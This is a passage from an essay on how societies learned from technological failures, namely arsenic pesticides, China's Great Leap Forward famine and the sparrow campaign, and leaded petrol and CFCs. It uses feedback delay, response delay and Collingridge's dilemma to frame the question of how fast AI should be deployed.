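# Large-scale technological failures, what societies learned from them, and the pace of AI deployment

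## What it takes to learn from a failed deployment

Societies discover many of a new technology's harms only by using it. Engineers and regulators test drugs, aircraft and pesticides before they go on sale, but the tests cover a small part of what happens once millions of people have used them for years. The people responsible may catch and correct a serious harm within days, or it may build up for decades while the technology spreads. This difference now matters for artificial intelligence (AI), where companies release new systems in quick succession and rely partly on public use to reveal their faults. People who favour fast release expect to find and fix problems along the way, while those who want slower release doubt that the problems will show in time, or that anyone will still be able to fix them.

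### The steps of trial and error

*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, describes how beekeepers began losing bees in the 1870s, soon after farmers took up inorganic pesticides. Orchard owners were sceptical but paid attention, because they needed the bees for pollination. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over, and the orchard owners quickly complied.

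This story includes every step that trial and error needs. After a harm occurs, someone notices it, someone identifies the cause, the news reaches a person able to act, that person acts, and the lesson stays in force. If any of these steps fails, the harm continues or comes back. In the later history of American pesticides and other chemicals, each of these steps failed at least once.

Harm may build too slowly for people to notice. A few early tests suggested that arsenic sprays would damage the soil, but farmers saw a larger usable crop each season, so they kept spraying. By the 1920s some orchard soils held as much as 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural level, and growers struggled to keep young trees alive in them. Harm can also go unnoticed because nobody tests for it. American industry was using more than sixty thousand chemicals in the 1980s, and toxicologists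 had adequately tested only about two thousand of them to see whether they caused cancer.

Identifying the cause of a failure is hard. When an illness spread through southern New Jersey and Philadelphia in 1925, newspapers wrongly blamed pesticide residues on fruit, although inspectors who investigated did find apples with very high residues. Coincidence can also make a change look effective. Morone and Woodhouse point out that if crime falls after a police force changes its tactics, the real cause may be the economy or even the weather.

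A correct finding still has to reach the people who could use it. Under a 1976 law, American manufacturers must notify the Environmental Protection Agency before they produce a new chemical. In about half of the notices, manufacturers withheld at least one item as confidential, which made it hard for outsiders to check the agency's decisions. People who do receive a finding may lack the power or the wish to act on it. The US Department of Agriculture spent a decade trying to teach fruit growers about arsenic residues, with little success. Exporters limited the residues only after the British government threatened, in the mid-1920s, to ban American produce altogether.

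The last failure is to learn too narrow a lesson. Farmers' organisations came to demand insecticides that were as effective as arsenic but less toxic. DDT, which came into use in the 1940s, persisted in the environment, as arsenic had, and accumulated in birds and other wildlife.

### Two delays and two kinds of reversibility

How long a harmful deployment runs depends on two delays. **Feedback delay** is the time between a deployment and the first evidence that would let an attentive observer see its harm. **Response delay** is the time between that evidence and an effective halt or correction. For the beekeepers, the feedback delay was short, since the bees died soon after spraying, but the response delay was perhaps two decades.

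Feedback delays and response delays are worth distinguishing because they have different causes. If a cancer takes twenty years to develop, even an honest and watchful regulator will get feedback late. Long response delays usually have to do with law, money or power. Published figures often combine the two kinds of delay. Morone and Woodhouse say that persuasive evidence against DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, but evidence exists before it persuades anyone, so some of those years were response delay.

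Reversibility also comes in two kinds. A decision is reversible if people can stop or withdraw the deployment at acceptable cost. A harm is reversible if they can repair the damage after the deployment has stopped. All four combinations occur in ordinary life:

- A town retimes its traffic lights and causes jams. It restores the old timings the next day and the jams clear. Both the decision and the harm are reversible.
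- A teenager listens to loud music through headphones for years. She can take them off at any moment, but the hearing she has lost will not return. The decision is reversible and the harm is not.
- A town has grown up along a busy through road. Residents would sleep normally within days if the traffic went away, but there is no other route and the town cannot afford to build one. Here the harm is reversible and the decision is not.
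- A homeowner fells a two-hundred-year-old oak to make room for an extension. She cannot afford to pull the extension down, and doing so would not bring back the tree. Neither is reversible.

The headphones are the case most likely to mislead. A maker's ability to withdraw a product means that the decision to release it can be reversed, but it doesn't show that the harm can be undone.

### Why the speed of a rollout matters

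Suppose a product gains new users at a constant rate *r*. If the harm takes time *F* to show (the feedback delay) and someone takes a further time *R* to stop the deployment (the response delay), then *r* × (*F* + *R*) people are exposed before the halt. With 10,000 new users a month, a feedback delay of nine months and a response delay of three, 120,000 people are exposed. Shortening either delay by a month reduces that number by 10,000.

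Successful products often grow by doubling, which changes the calculation. Suppose a product starts with 10,000 users, and that number doubles every three months. The product harms one user in a thousand, and a first use is enough to cause the harm, which appears nine months later.

| Months since launch | Users so far | Cases visible | Cases already caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10 |
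| 3 | 20,000 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | 40,000 | 0 | 40 |
| 9 | 80,000 | 10 | 80 |
| 12 | 160,000 | 20 | 160 |

If a product's users double every three months and its harms take nine months to appear, the product has eight times as many users when the first cases appear as it had when those cases were caused. If a regulator sees ten cases and halts the product that day, seventy more will still appear. If she takes three months to act, the total doubles from 80 to 160. As long as users keep doubling at this rate, the cases already caused will remain eight times the cases seen. If the product instead gained the same number of users each month, that ratio would shrink over time.

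A staged rollout, in which a product goes to a small group first and is released more widely only after someone has examined the results, changes the outcome a good deal. If the company had held the product at 10,000 users for nine months, the product would have caused ten cases and the company would then have known about them. Everyone else would have had to wait nine months for any benefits, a trade-off that economists have modelled formally. Small groups also miss rare harms. If the product injured one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 people would have only about a one in ten chance of finding even one case. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take roughly 300,000 people.

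### Collingridge's dilemma

The arithmetic uses a fixed response delay, but in practice the delay tends to lengthen as a technology spreads. The British scholar David Collingridge wrote *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) about this problem. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

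His example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have altered its design and use, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too. This growth of investments, habits and interests around a technology is called entrenchment. A US Senate committee encountered this problem in the 1970s with vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make PVC plastic. By then, the committee noted, about 1 per cent of the country's gross national product was tied to the industry, and acting against the chemical was far harder than it would have been when manufacturers could still have developed alternatives.

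Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised people to prefer technologies that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply, do little damage while they last, and cost little to undo. This favours low fixed costs, many small units rather than a few huge ones, and keeping several options open. He listed long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs that a technology is hard to correct, and he found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Genus and Stirling, summarising Collingridge, add that competition can make matters worse when rivals all race to perfect the same design and nobody explores another.

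The philosopher Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money. How much a developer should spend depends on how bad and how frequent the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says no one can predict. If the mistakes turn out to be trivial, the money was wasted. Croy more modestly advises keeping at least some correctable options among the alternatives under development and using whatever forecasts are available. He notes that an electric car in 1990 was far less of an unknown than a petrol car in 1908.

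Croy is right that the principle doesn't determine how much to spend on following it, but calling it useless without a forecast seems too strong. People can see that a power station will be expensive to abandon without knowing what will go wrong with it. Genus and Stirling also read Collingridge as allowing that people can avoid big mistakes by studying a class of similar decisions, even when they know little about the particular technology. This is the main reason to study old failures. The tension Collingridge described is also stronger for some technologies than for others. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, societies have managed risks better where they understood how the harm comes about, even when the technology was new.

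### Popper's case for small reforms

Collingridge drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who had made a similar argument about politics in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944) and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper contrasted "utopian" engineering, which remodels a whole society according to a blueprint, with "piecemeal" engineering, which changes one institution at a time to deal with a concrete problem such as unemployment. Econlib's *fine tuning policy* quotes his description of the piecemeal reformer, who goes step by step, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved".

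The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives several reasons why Popper preferred small reforms to wholesale redesign. Any reform has unintended effects, and larger reforms have more of them. When a government changes many institutions at once, it cannot tell which change produced which result, so even an honest planner learns little. Wholesale redesign also needs concentrated power, and rulers who hold such power tend to punish criticism and so don't hear about their own mistakes. Finally, planners who are sure of their goal will accept a great deal of suffering to reach it.

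Many small steps can still add up to something nobody can reverse, as individual car purchases did. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell which kind of engineering is under way. When Popper wrote these books, he counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, before the outside world knew the full extent of their horrors. He later became an outspoken opponent of Soviet communism.

### Making trial and error safer

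Morone and Woodhouse asked why the United States had suffered no civilian catastrophe even though it had widely adopted nuclear reactors and synthetic chemicals, often with little idea of the consequences. They concluded that ordinary trial and error works well when the effects of errors are bearable and understandable feedback arrives fairly promptly. Many modern technologies fail to meet one or both conditions. A trial may affect the whole planet, the damage may be permanent, the evidence may take decades to appear, and there may be too many hazards for anyone to monitor.

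They proposed keeping trial and error but changing the conditions under which it happens. Regulators should first set up protections to limit the damage from mistakes, and make them stricter than the likely risk requires. They should then reduce the uncertainty through deliberate testing and by monitoring experience, starting with the gravest hazards, and loosen or tighten the protections according to what they find.

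Research on recombinant DNA, which splices genetic material from one organism into another, came closest to this pattern. In the mid-1970s the US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest. Scientists then ran worst-case tests in the laboratory. The feared hazards did not appear, and the agency eventually lifted all the prohibitions and most of the containment rules. Nuclear regulation, by contrast, grew stricter over the years. Engineers could not usefully test a full reactor accident, because a deliberate meltdown would show only one of the many courses a meltdown might take.

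Slow feedback calls for trying several approaches at once. The builders of the first atomic bomb pursued several methods of enriching uranium in parallel because they had no time to wait for the result of one before trying another.

Caution can also go too far. A 1958 American law banned any amount of a food additive that caused cancer in laboratory animals. Once chemists could detect tiny traces of suspect substances in almost all foods, regulators could no longer apply the law as written.

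The book itself gives reasons to discount its good news somewhat. It describes recombinant DNA as the easiest of its five cases because scientists could both contain and test the hazard, so the model fits best where both are possible. It also acknowledges that the American record may owe something to luck, and that cancers from the chemicals of the previous twenty years could still appear.

### The historical cases

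The failures examined next include a famine, two slow poisonings of the environment, a drug, two aircraft, a nuclear reactor and two pieces of software. Their delays run from hours to decades, and they differ in whether people could reverse the decision, the harm, both or neither. In some cases a government or a company controlled the evidence, while in others independent scientists could collect and publish it themselves. These cases are well known because they went badly wrong, so they are not a random sample and cannot show how often new technologies fail.

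## The Great Leap Forward: a national experiment whose bad news was punished

In January 1958 the Chinese government launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to overtake Britain's industrial output within fifteen years and America's within twenty or thirty. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, killed more people than any other in recorded history. Signs of hunger appeared within about a year of the launch, but the campaign continued, largely because officials had strong reasons to hide the hunger and the country's leaders punished people who spoke about it.

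### What the government changed in 1958

Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, wanted farmers to pay for industry. The state needed grain to feed growing cities and to exchange abroad for machinery, and Mao expected large collective farms to produce far more of it than small household plots. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) points out that experience seemed to support him, because harvests had grown as collectives spread between 1953 and 1957. The leaders concluded that collectives had caused the growth.

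By the end of 1958 nearly all peasants belonged to communes, which averaged about 5,000 households each. The communes took over private land and stopped families from cooking at home, so everyone ate in communal kitchens. This gave officials a new way to control people. According to the 8964 Museum, a memorial museum, those who disobeyed had to go without meals.

Villagers built small furnaces in fields and backyards to make steel, and much of the metal was useless. The government also recruited 16.4 million rural workers to the cities in 1958, about twice the previous year's industrial workforce. Officials ordered close planting, in which farmers set seedlings far more densely than usual, on the theory that plants of the same species would not compete with each other. The plants did compete for light, water and nutrients, and many of the crops failed. Meanwhile, millions of people joined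 a drive to exterminate rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows.

The government introduced nearly all of these measures across the country in about a year, rather than trying them in a few counties first. Hardly any region still farmed in the old way, so officials had little to compare the results with. They also could not separate the effects of the different measures. If a harvest failed, the cause might be the missing workers, the crowded seedlings, the communal kitchens or the weather. Popper had warned of this problem with wholesale reform.

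### How false harvest reports led to hunger

Local officials competed to report record harvests, and the statistical service that might have checked their reports had largely broken down. In December 1958 the party's Central Committee announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, twice the 185 million of 1957, according to *The Great Famine*, a chapter on the historian Bevin Alexander's website. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) shows, using figures that the government corrected after Mao's death, that the amount of grain per person had hardly changed.

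The state collected its share of the grain each November. It set every region's quota in advance, based on past harvests and expected growth, and could not easily change the quota if the crop turned out badly. In 1959 grain output fell by 15 per cent, but the state increased its share, which was then nearly 60 per cent higher than two years earlier.

An official who had reported a record crop could hardly admit that the grain did not exist. Many officials accused peasants of hiding grain, and the party ran campaigns to find it, some of them violent. Families could not legally keep their own grain or move elsewhere to find food. Survivors remembered the communal kitchens serving large meals at first and then suddenly running out. By early 1960 many villages had eaten everything the state had left them from the 1959 harvest.

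The government had grain during these years. In the late 1950s it exported about 2 per cent of the harvest and put four to five million tonnes a year into reserves against natural disasters. It began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960, when it sent workers back to their villages and let households cook their own meals and grow sweet potatoes again. In 1961 it finally shipped large amounts of grain to the countryside, started importing more than it exported, and used up thirty million tonnes of reserves. By the calorie figures that Meng and colleagues use, that much grain would keep more than 350 million people alive for a year.

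### The Lushan conference

China's leaders had heard about the problems well before the worst of the famine. In the winter of 1958 and the following spring, Mao criticised exaggerated reports, and the party relaxed some of its policies. Senior officials met at Lushan in July 1959 to discuss the campaign.

After seeing conditions in the countryside, Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a private letter that praised the Great Leap's achievements but criticised the waste in the steel drive and the habit of exaggeration. Mao circulated the letter and treated it as an attack on party policy. The party removed Peng from his post and began a nationwide campaign against "right deviation", in which it purged or penalised more than three million of its members.

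Officials had to report the next harvest a few weeks later, and anyone who admitted to a poor crop now risked looking like a supporter of Peng. The state took an unusually large share of that harvest, and deaths peaked in the first months of 1960. The feedback delay was about a year. The response delay lasted up to two more years, and most of the victims died during it.

Peng's dismissal may not explain all of that delay. Meng and colleagues put more weight on poor communications and a quota system that was slow to adjust, which would have caused trouble even if reports had been honest. But the party had begun to retreat from the campaign before Lushan and resumed it afterwards.

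### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million (the demographer Ansley Coale, 1981) to 45 million (the historian Frank Dikötter, 2010). The Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* uses a middle figure of 30 million, roughly one in twenty Chinese people.

Nobody counted famine deaths at the time, so researchers estimate how many people died in those years and subtract the number who would have died anyway. Both numbers are uncertain. A 2013 *New York Times* report, excerpted in Facts and Details' *Great Famine of Maoist-Era China*, attributes the wide range of estimates to different assumptions about the normal death rate and about how many deaths the official statistics missed. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand a year lowers the three-year estimate by about two million deaths.

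The records are also inconsistent. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on the killing of sparrows, compares provincial statistics with county histories that local committees published decades later. The death rate doubled between 1957 and 1960 in the provincial figures but tripled in the county figures.

### Why the harvest fell and who starved

The government blamed bad weather and called the period the "Three Years of Natural Disasters". Weather probably did some of the damage, but similar weather in earlier years had not caused such large losses.

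In *The Great Leap Forward*, Li and Yang (2005) attribute 61 per cent of the fall in grain output to two policies. The state moved workers and other resources from farming into industry, and it took so much grain that the remaining farmers were too hungry to work properly. Hunger in one winter therefore reduced the next year's crop, and output fell by another 16 per cent in 1960.

In an early version of this research, An and colleagues gathered provincial records and surveyed local archives and agricultural experts to fill gaps. They then estimated how grain output depended on labour, land, weather, the food available to workers and several other factors, and calculated how much each had contributed to the collapse. They attributed over 80 per cent of it to the same two policies and about 16 per cent to weather. The later version lowered the policies' share to 61 per cent, so the exact share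 is uncertain, but both versions attribute most of the decline to the two policies.

A smaller harvest alone doesn't explain the deaths. Meng and colleagues studied 19 provinces, where about 87 per cent of the famine's deaths occurred, and calculated how much food the countryside kept after the state had taken its share. Rural people needed about 804 calories a day on average to stay alive. The 1959 harvest left them with about 2,329 each, almost three times as much. If these figures are even roughly right, the famine could have killed so many people only if some rural areas had far less food than others.

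The researchers then found, unexpectedly, that provinces that produced more grain per person had higher death rates in the famine years, but not in other years. Because officials had falsified the production figures, the researchers also estimated production from weather and growing conditions. At county level, they used the 1990 census to count survivors born around the time of the famine. Both checks showed the same pattern.

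They attribute it to the way the state set its quotas. Suppose two regions have the same number of people, and the state fixes quotas before the harvest that are meant to leave ten units of grain per person in each. The harvest then comes in a quarter below expectations in both regions.

| Grain per person | Productive region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 20 | 12 |
| Quota fixed in advance | 10 | 2 |
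| Actual harvest | 15 | 9 |
| Left to eat | 5 | 7 |

If people need six units to survive, the two regions together have just enough, but people in the productive region starve because the state takes more grain from them, having counted on a surplus that did not arrive. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths, which leaves more than half to be explained by other causes. Poor provinces whose harvests fell steeply also suffered terribly. After the famine the state kept much the same system but cut its share of the harvest from nearly 30 per cent at the peak to about 10 per cent by 1965.

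Ambition may have led some provincial leaders to procure more grain than others. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked lower and had more to gain from promotion. It reported that provinces under alternate members had about 3 per cent higher excess procurement and about 1.11 more deaths per thousand people, and that political rank explained nearly 17 per cent of the excess death rate.

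These numbers are now in serious doubt. In 2023 the editors of the American Political Science Review, which had published the paper, warned in an expression of concern that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The original data are no longer available. In *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) instead compared officials ranked close to the line between alternate and full membership, and again concluded that rank affected how much grain they took. Ambition remains a plausible cause, but the 2011 figures are too doubtful to show how large its effect was.

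### The killing of the sparrows

Sparrows eat grain, and farmers complained about them to Mao in 1955. Biologists warned that sparrows also eat insects, which make up as much as 70 to 80 per cent of young birds' diet. Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reminded the leadership that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, then suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import more birds. Zhu asked for further research before any decision.

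Mao went ahead, and in 1958 millions of people destroyed nests, shot birds with slingshots and banged pots to keep sparrows in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. People killed about two billion sparrows in two years. By 1959 insects were spreading through the countryside and stripping the leaves from city trees.

No one had counted the sparrows, so Frank and colleagues used modern sightings and climate and soil data to estimate how well each county suited them. They compared harvests in 610 rural counties before and after the campaign. Counties that suited sparrows better had larger losses once the birds were gone. An increase in suitability of one standard deviation, a measure of how much counties typically differ, went with a further fall of 5.3 per cent in rice and 8.7 per cent in wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to insects, did better in the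 counties that suited sparrows.

Deaths were 9.6 per cent higher in counties well suited to sparrows, and the researchers estimate that the campaign killed nearly two million people. The state made the toll worse by raising grain quotas in these counties, apparently because it expected the campaign to increase harvests.

These estimates come from a working paper and depend on several indirect steps. Nobody recorded insect outbreaks county by county, so the researchers could not observe the step between missing birds and lost crops. Other Great Leap policies, including steel production, were also under way. The pattern held when the researchers checked whether those policies, or better farmland in areas with many sparrows, could explain it. The contrast between rice and sweet potatoes is also hard to explain without insects.

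The government reversed this mistake faster than the others. In November 1959 the Academy's party secretary sent Mao a report with detailed evidence on what sparrows eat. Mao read it and called off the killing in March 1960, months after he had turned on Peng. He probably accepted the report partly because it dealt with a narrow question, and he could act on it without admitting that the whole campaign was failing. By then sparrows had nearly disappeared from China, and the government reportedly imported 250,000 from the Soviet Union. Rice and wheat yields recovered gradually.

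VoxDev, a website on development economics, draws several lessons from this research, including that planners failed to anticipate indirect effects and that campaigns that override scientists are dangerous. The danger of overriding scientists seems the more important of the two here, because Zhu foresaw the indirect effects and told the people in charge.

### Would a free press and elections have prevented the famine?

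The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) and earlier work that no substantial famine has ever happened in an independent democracy with a reasonably free press. Newspapers report hunger while there is still time to act, and politicians who face voters and opposition parties have a strong reason to act. In the terms used here, a free press shortens the feedback delay and elections shorten the response delay. Sen mainly compared China with India, which was also very poor but had no famine on anything like this scale after independence in 1947. He also noted that Mao told a large meeting of officials in 1962 that without democracy, leaders do not know what is happening below them.

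Sen claimed that democracy is enough to prevent famine, not that every dictatorship will suffer one, so China's later history is consistent with his claim. The country has had no great famine since 1961, although it still has neither a free press nor competitive elections. Meng and colleagues suggest that it escaped another because of lower quotas, grain imports and the end of the most extreme policies.

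It is harder to show that democracy prevented famine in the countries that avoided it. Ó Gráda (2007), in *The Ripple that Drowns*, observes that major famines have become rare, and that when crops fail, public action, markets and food aid together usually limit the deaths. Some of that help reaches countries whatever their form of government. Critics also point to the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967, where people went hungry under an elected government, although scholars dispute how many died. How well Sen's rule holds depends partly on how many deaths count as a famine.

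Sen and his co-author Jean Drèze themselves pointed out a more troubling limit, which is that India's newspapers and elections had done much less about everyday malnutrition than about sudden starvation. In the 1980s India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference added up to more deaths every eight years or so than the whole Chinese famine had caused. A free press is less effective against harms that are gradual and hard to photograph, as many technological harms are.

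The political scientist James Scott reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that the worst state projects combine four things: a wish to make society simple enough to administer from above, great confidence in scientific planning, a government willing to use force, and a public too weak to resist. All four were present in China in 1958. Scott also stressed how much planners lose when they ignore practical local knowledge, such as a farmer's sense of how far apart to plant rice.

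Yet centrally run campaigns do not always fail. Infectious disease killed relatively few people in this famine, and Meng and colleagues report that historians partly credit the government's earlier public health work and its use of DDT. In that work, officials used methods that others had already tried.

### Was it an experiment or a crime?

One reasonable objection is that the Great Leap was not an experiment, because people who run experiments want to know the results. Mao's government punished people who reported them, stopped starving villagers from leaving and let officials use food as a weapon. On this view, the famine was a political crime, and better monitoring would not have helped because leaders did not want to hear the findings.

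The leaders also had an obvious precedent to learn from in the Soviet Union, where collectivisation had led to a famine in 1932 and 1933 that killed up to 6.5 million people. *Comparing the Soviet and Chinese Famines* (2016) describes how cities in both countries grew quickly while farmers struggled to feed them. The Soviet urban population rose from 26 million to 38 million in five years. The Soviet government made the lesson easier to ignore by denying the famine for decades, much as it later hid problems in its nuclear industry.

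The objection is right about who was responsible, but the leaders also made real mistakes of fact. They seem to have believed that killing sparrows would save grain, and they stopped when they saw evidence that it didn't. The famine is therefore good evidence of what can happen when the people who order a change also control the reports about it. It is a poor guide to how often new technologies go wrong and, because commune members could not refuse to take part, to products that people can stop using.

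### Household farming after 1978

China's leaders ended the worst policies in the early 1960s, but they told the public that bad weather and corrupt local officials had caused the disaster, and they kept collective farming. In 1961 officials in Anhui, the province with the highest death rate, let households farm their own plots in return for a fixed delivery of grain. Mao stopped this in 1962.

The idea returned in Anhui in 1978, two years after Mao's death. Families in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided up the collective's land, and the provincial leadership tolerated such arrangements. Other places still farmed collectively, so officials could compare the harvests. The central government first allowed household farming in poor areas and then more widely, and by the end of 1983 almost every village had adopted it. The comparison was far from perfect, partly because the state also raised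 the price it paid for grain in 1979.

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann has shown that this became a common way of making policy in China, with local officials trying something and central leaders deciding whether to extend it. Frank and colleagues describe this as a deliberate move away from national campaigns after several had failed. Heilmann traces the method back to the party's early rural bases, before it took power in 1949, so Mao's government already knew how to run local trials when it launched the Great Leap. Later governments did not always use them either. In 1980, while household farming was still spreading province by province, the government extended the one-child policy to almost the whole country.

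## Leaded petrol and CFCs: two slow harms, one corrected much sooner

For about forty years, the American companies that sold leaded petrol paid for nearly all the research into whether it was harming the public. This funding let them limit bad news without punishing people, whereas China's leaders had punished officials who reported hunger. Lead from car exhausts built up in people's bodies almost everywhere, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

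Thomas Midgley, the General Motors (GM) engineer whose team discovered the lead additive for petrol, also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that later thinned the ozone layer. Both products seemed safe in ordinary use but slowly did damage across the planet. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs thirteen years after scientists first warned about them, but the first national limits on leaded petrol came nearly fifty years after the first warnings.

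### Two products from one laboratory

In early car engines, some of the fuel exploded at the wrong moment. This "knocking" wasted power and damaged the engine. In 1921 Midgley's team found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped it, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. GM's researchers knew that alcohol worked too, but GM could use patents to control the sale of tetraethyl lead, and not of alcohol. According to Kovarik's history of the controversy, *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*, executives protected their profits by falsely claiming that there was no alternative.

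CFCs solved a safety problem. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. GM owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, and in 1928 Midgley and two colleagues produced a gas that was neither flammable nor poisonous. Manufacturers later put CFCs and related chemicals into air conditioners, firefighting foam and hairspray, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO).

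Midgley promoted both products by trying them on himself. In October 1924 he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters and breathed the vapour for about a minute, although he had needed a long rest the year before to recover from lead poisoning. In 1930 he inhaled a CFC before an audience of chemists and used it to blow out a candle. He was right that CFCs were safe to breathe, but such short demonstrations could not reveal damage that takes decades or happens fifteen kilometres above the ground.

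### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

A few days before Midgley's press conference, workers making tetraethyl lead at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 review, reports that 80 per cent of the affected workers had convulsions and five died. Men had also died at plants in Ohio and elsewhere in New Jersey. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the manufacturer stopped selling it while the government investigated.

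The workers' deaths quickly made the danger of handling concentrated tetraethyl lead obvious, but the harm that mattered most in the end came from the small amounts of lead dust the public would breathe from exhausts, year after year. Better ventilation could protect factory workers without reducing the public's exposure.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, foresaw this problem in a speech in April 1925. *The New York Times* reported the speech, and *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes it at length. Henderson predicted that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

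The US Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, held a one-day conference on 20 May 1925 and then appointed a committee of experts. The committee, which had about seven months, examined 252 men in two Ohio cities, including drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. It also warned that longer and wider use might bring out chronic diseases that a short study would miss, and asked for publicly funded research to continue. Companies resumed sales in 1926.

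In 1959 the manufacturer asked to put more lead in each gallon. The Public Health Service agreed, but regretted that nobody had carried out the studies recommended in 1926. The committee had proposed something close to monitored release, but there was no money for the monitoring, so leaded petrol was sold without it.

### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor from Cincinnati whom GM had hired to study the hazards, told the 1925 conference that nobody should discard so useful a product on the basis of opinions. He said the companies would stop if anyone could show an actual danger to the public. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, credits this rule with setting a precedent for an industry that regulated itself voluntarily.

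The rule has some merit. People raise alarms about many products that turn out to be harmless, and stopping all of them would be costly. Kehoe also took the danger to factory workers seriously and helped make their work safer.

But under this rule sales continue until somebody finds evidence of harm, so how long they continue depends largely on who is looking for it. From 1925 until the 1960s that was mostly Kehoe, who became medical director of the company that sold the additive and ran an industry-funded laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The companies could therefore keep selling the additive while its harm was in doubt, and they also controlled most of the research that might have settled the question.

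Kehoe concluded that lead is naturally present in the human body, that the body gets rid of it, that it does no harm below a threshold of about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, and that the public's levels were well below that. He measured carefully, and many of his figures for lead intake and excretion were sound, but he mistook the levels he found in ordinary people for natural ones.

### Why universal exposure hid the harm

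Researchers find out whether a substance harms people by comparing those exposed to it with those who aren't. In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained that this method fails when everyone is exposed. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, he wrote, studies would lead doctors to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would cause most of the cases, but it could not explain why one person fell ill and another did not.

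Kehoe ran into this problem early. He compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with men at the same plant who did not, found lead in both groups, and took this as a sign that some lead was normal. He then tested villagers in Mexico who had little contact with industry. They also had lead in their bodies, but they had been exposed to it too, because they ate from lead-glazed pottery.

Doctors also rarely noticed this kind of damage in a single patient. Suppose lead lowers everyone's IQ by five points. No parent or teacher could tell, since nobody knows what a particular child would have scored otherwise. Test publishers also reset the average to 100 from time to time, so the national average would look the same. Yet if scores follow the usual bell curve, the share of people below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, would rise from about 2.3 to 4.8 per cent, or roughly five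 million more people in a country of 200 million.

### Patterson and the missing baseline

The missing comparison came from Clair Patterson, a geologist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who had no particular interest in petrol. He was using traces of lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, which in 1956 he put at about 4.55 billion years. Lead from the air, the glassware and his own hair kept contaminating his samples, so he built one of the first ultra-clean laboratories. He became one of the few people who could measure very small amounts of lead reliably.

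Patterson then measured lead in the sea and found more near the surface than in deep water. Deep water takes centuries to mix with surface water, so the extra lead had to be recent. In 1965 he used the composition of rocks and seawater to estimate how much lead people would carry without industry, and concluded that the average American carried about a hundred times that amount. He wrote that the public was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead* reports that some readers found the argument prophetic and others thought it absurd.

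Patterson later found records that needed fewer assumptions. Layers of Greenland ice preserve the air pollution of past centuries. He and his colleagues found about two hundred times as much lead in recent snow there as in ice from around 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940. Kehoe had looked across the world for people without industrial lead, and Patterson found them among Peruvians who had died some 1,600 years earlier. Their bones held several hundred times less lead than those of modern Americans.

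Patterson had shown that typical lead levels were not natural, which removed Kehoe's main reason for calling them safe, but none of this proved that those levels made anybody ill. The clearest early evidence of harm came in 1979 from the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman, who collected baby teeth from more than two thousand schoolchildren in Massachusetts. He could not find children without lead, so he compared those with the most lead in their teeth to those with the least. After he allowed for differences between their families, the children with the most lead scored about four and a half points lower on IQ tests.

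Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, presents Kehoe as representing the industrial outlook and Patterson the public health outlook, and asks why it took two years to put lead into petrol and sixty to take it out. Needleman was a leading opponent of the industry and hardly a neutral historian, but the government itself admitted in 1959 that the recommended studies had never been done, which supports his complaint.

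### Taking the lead out

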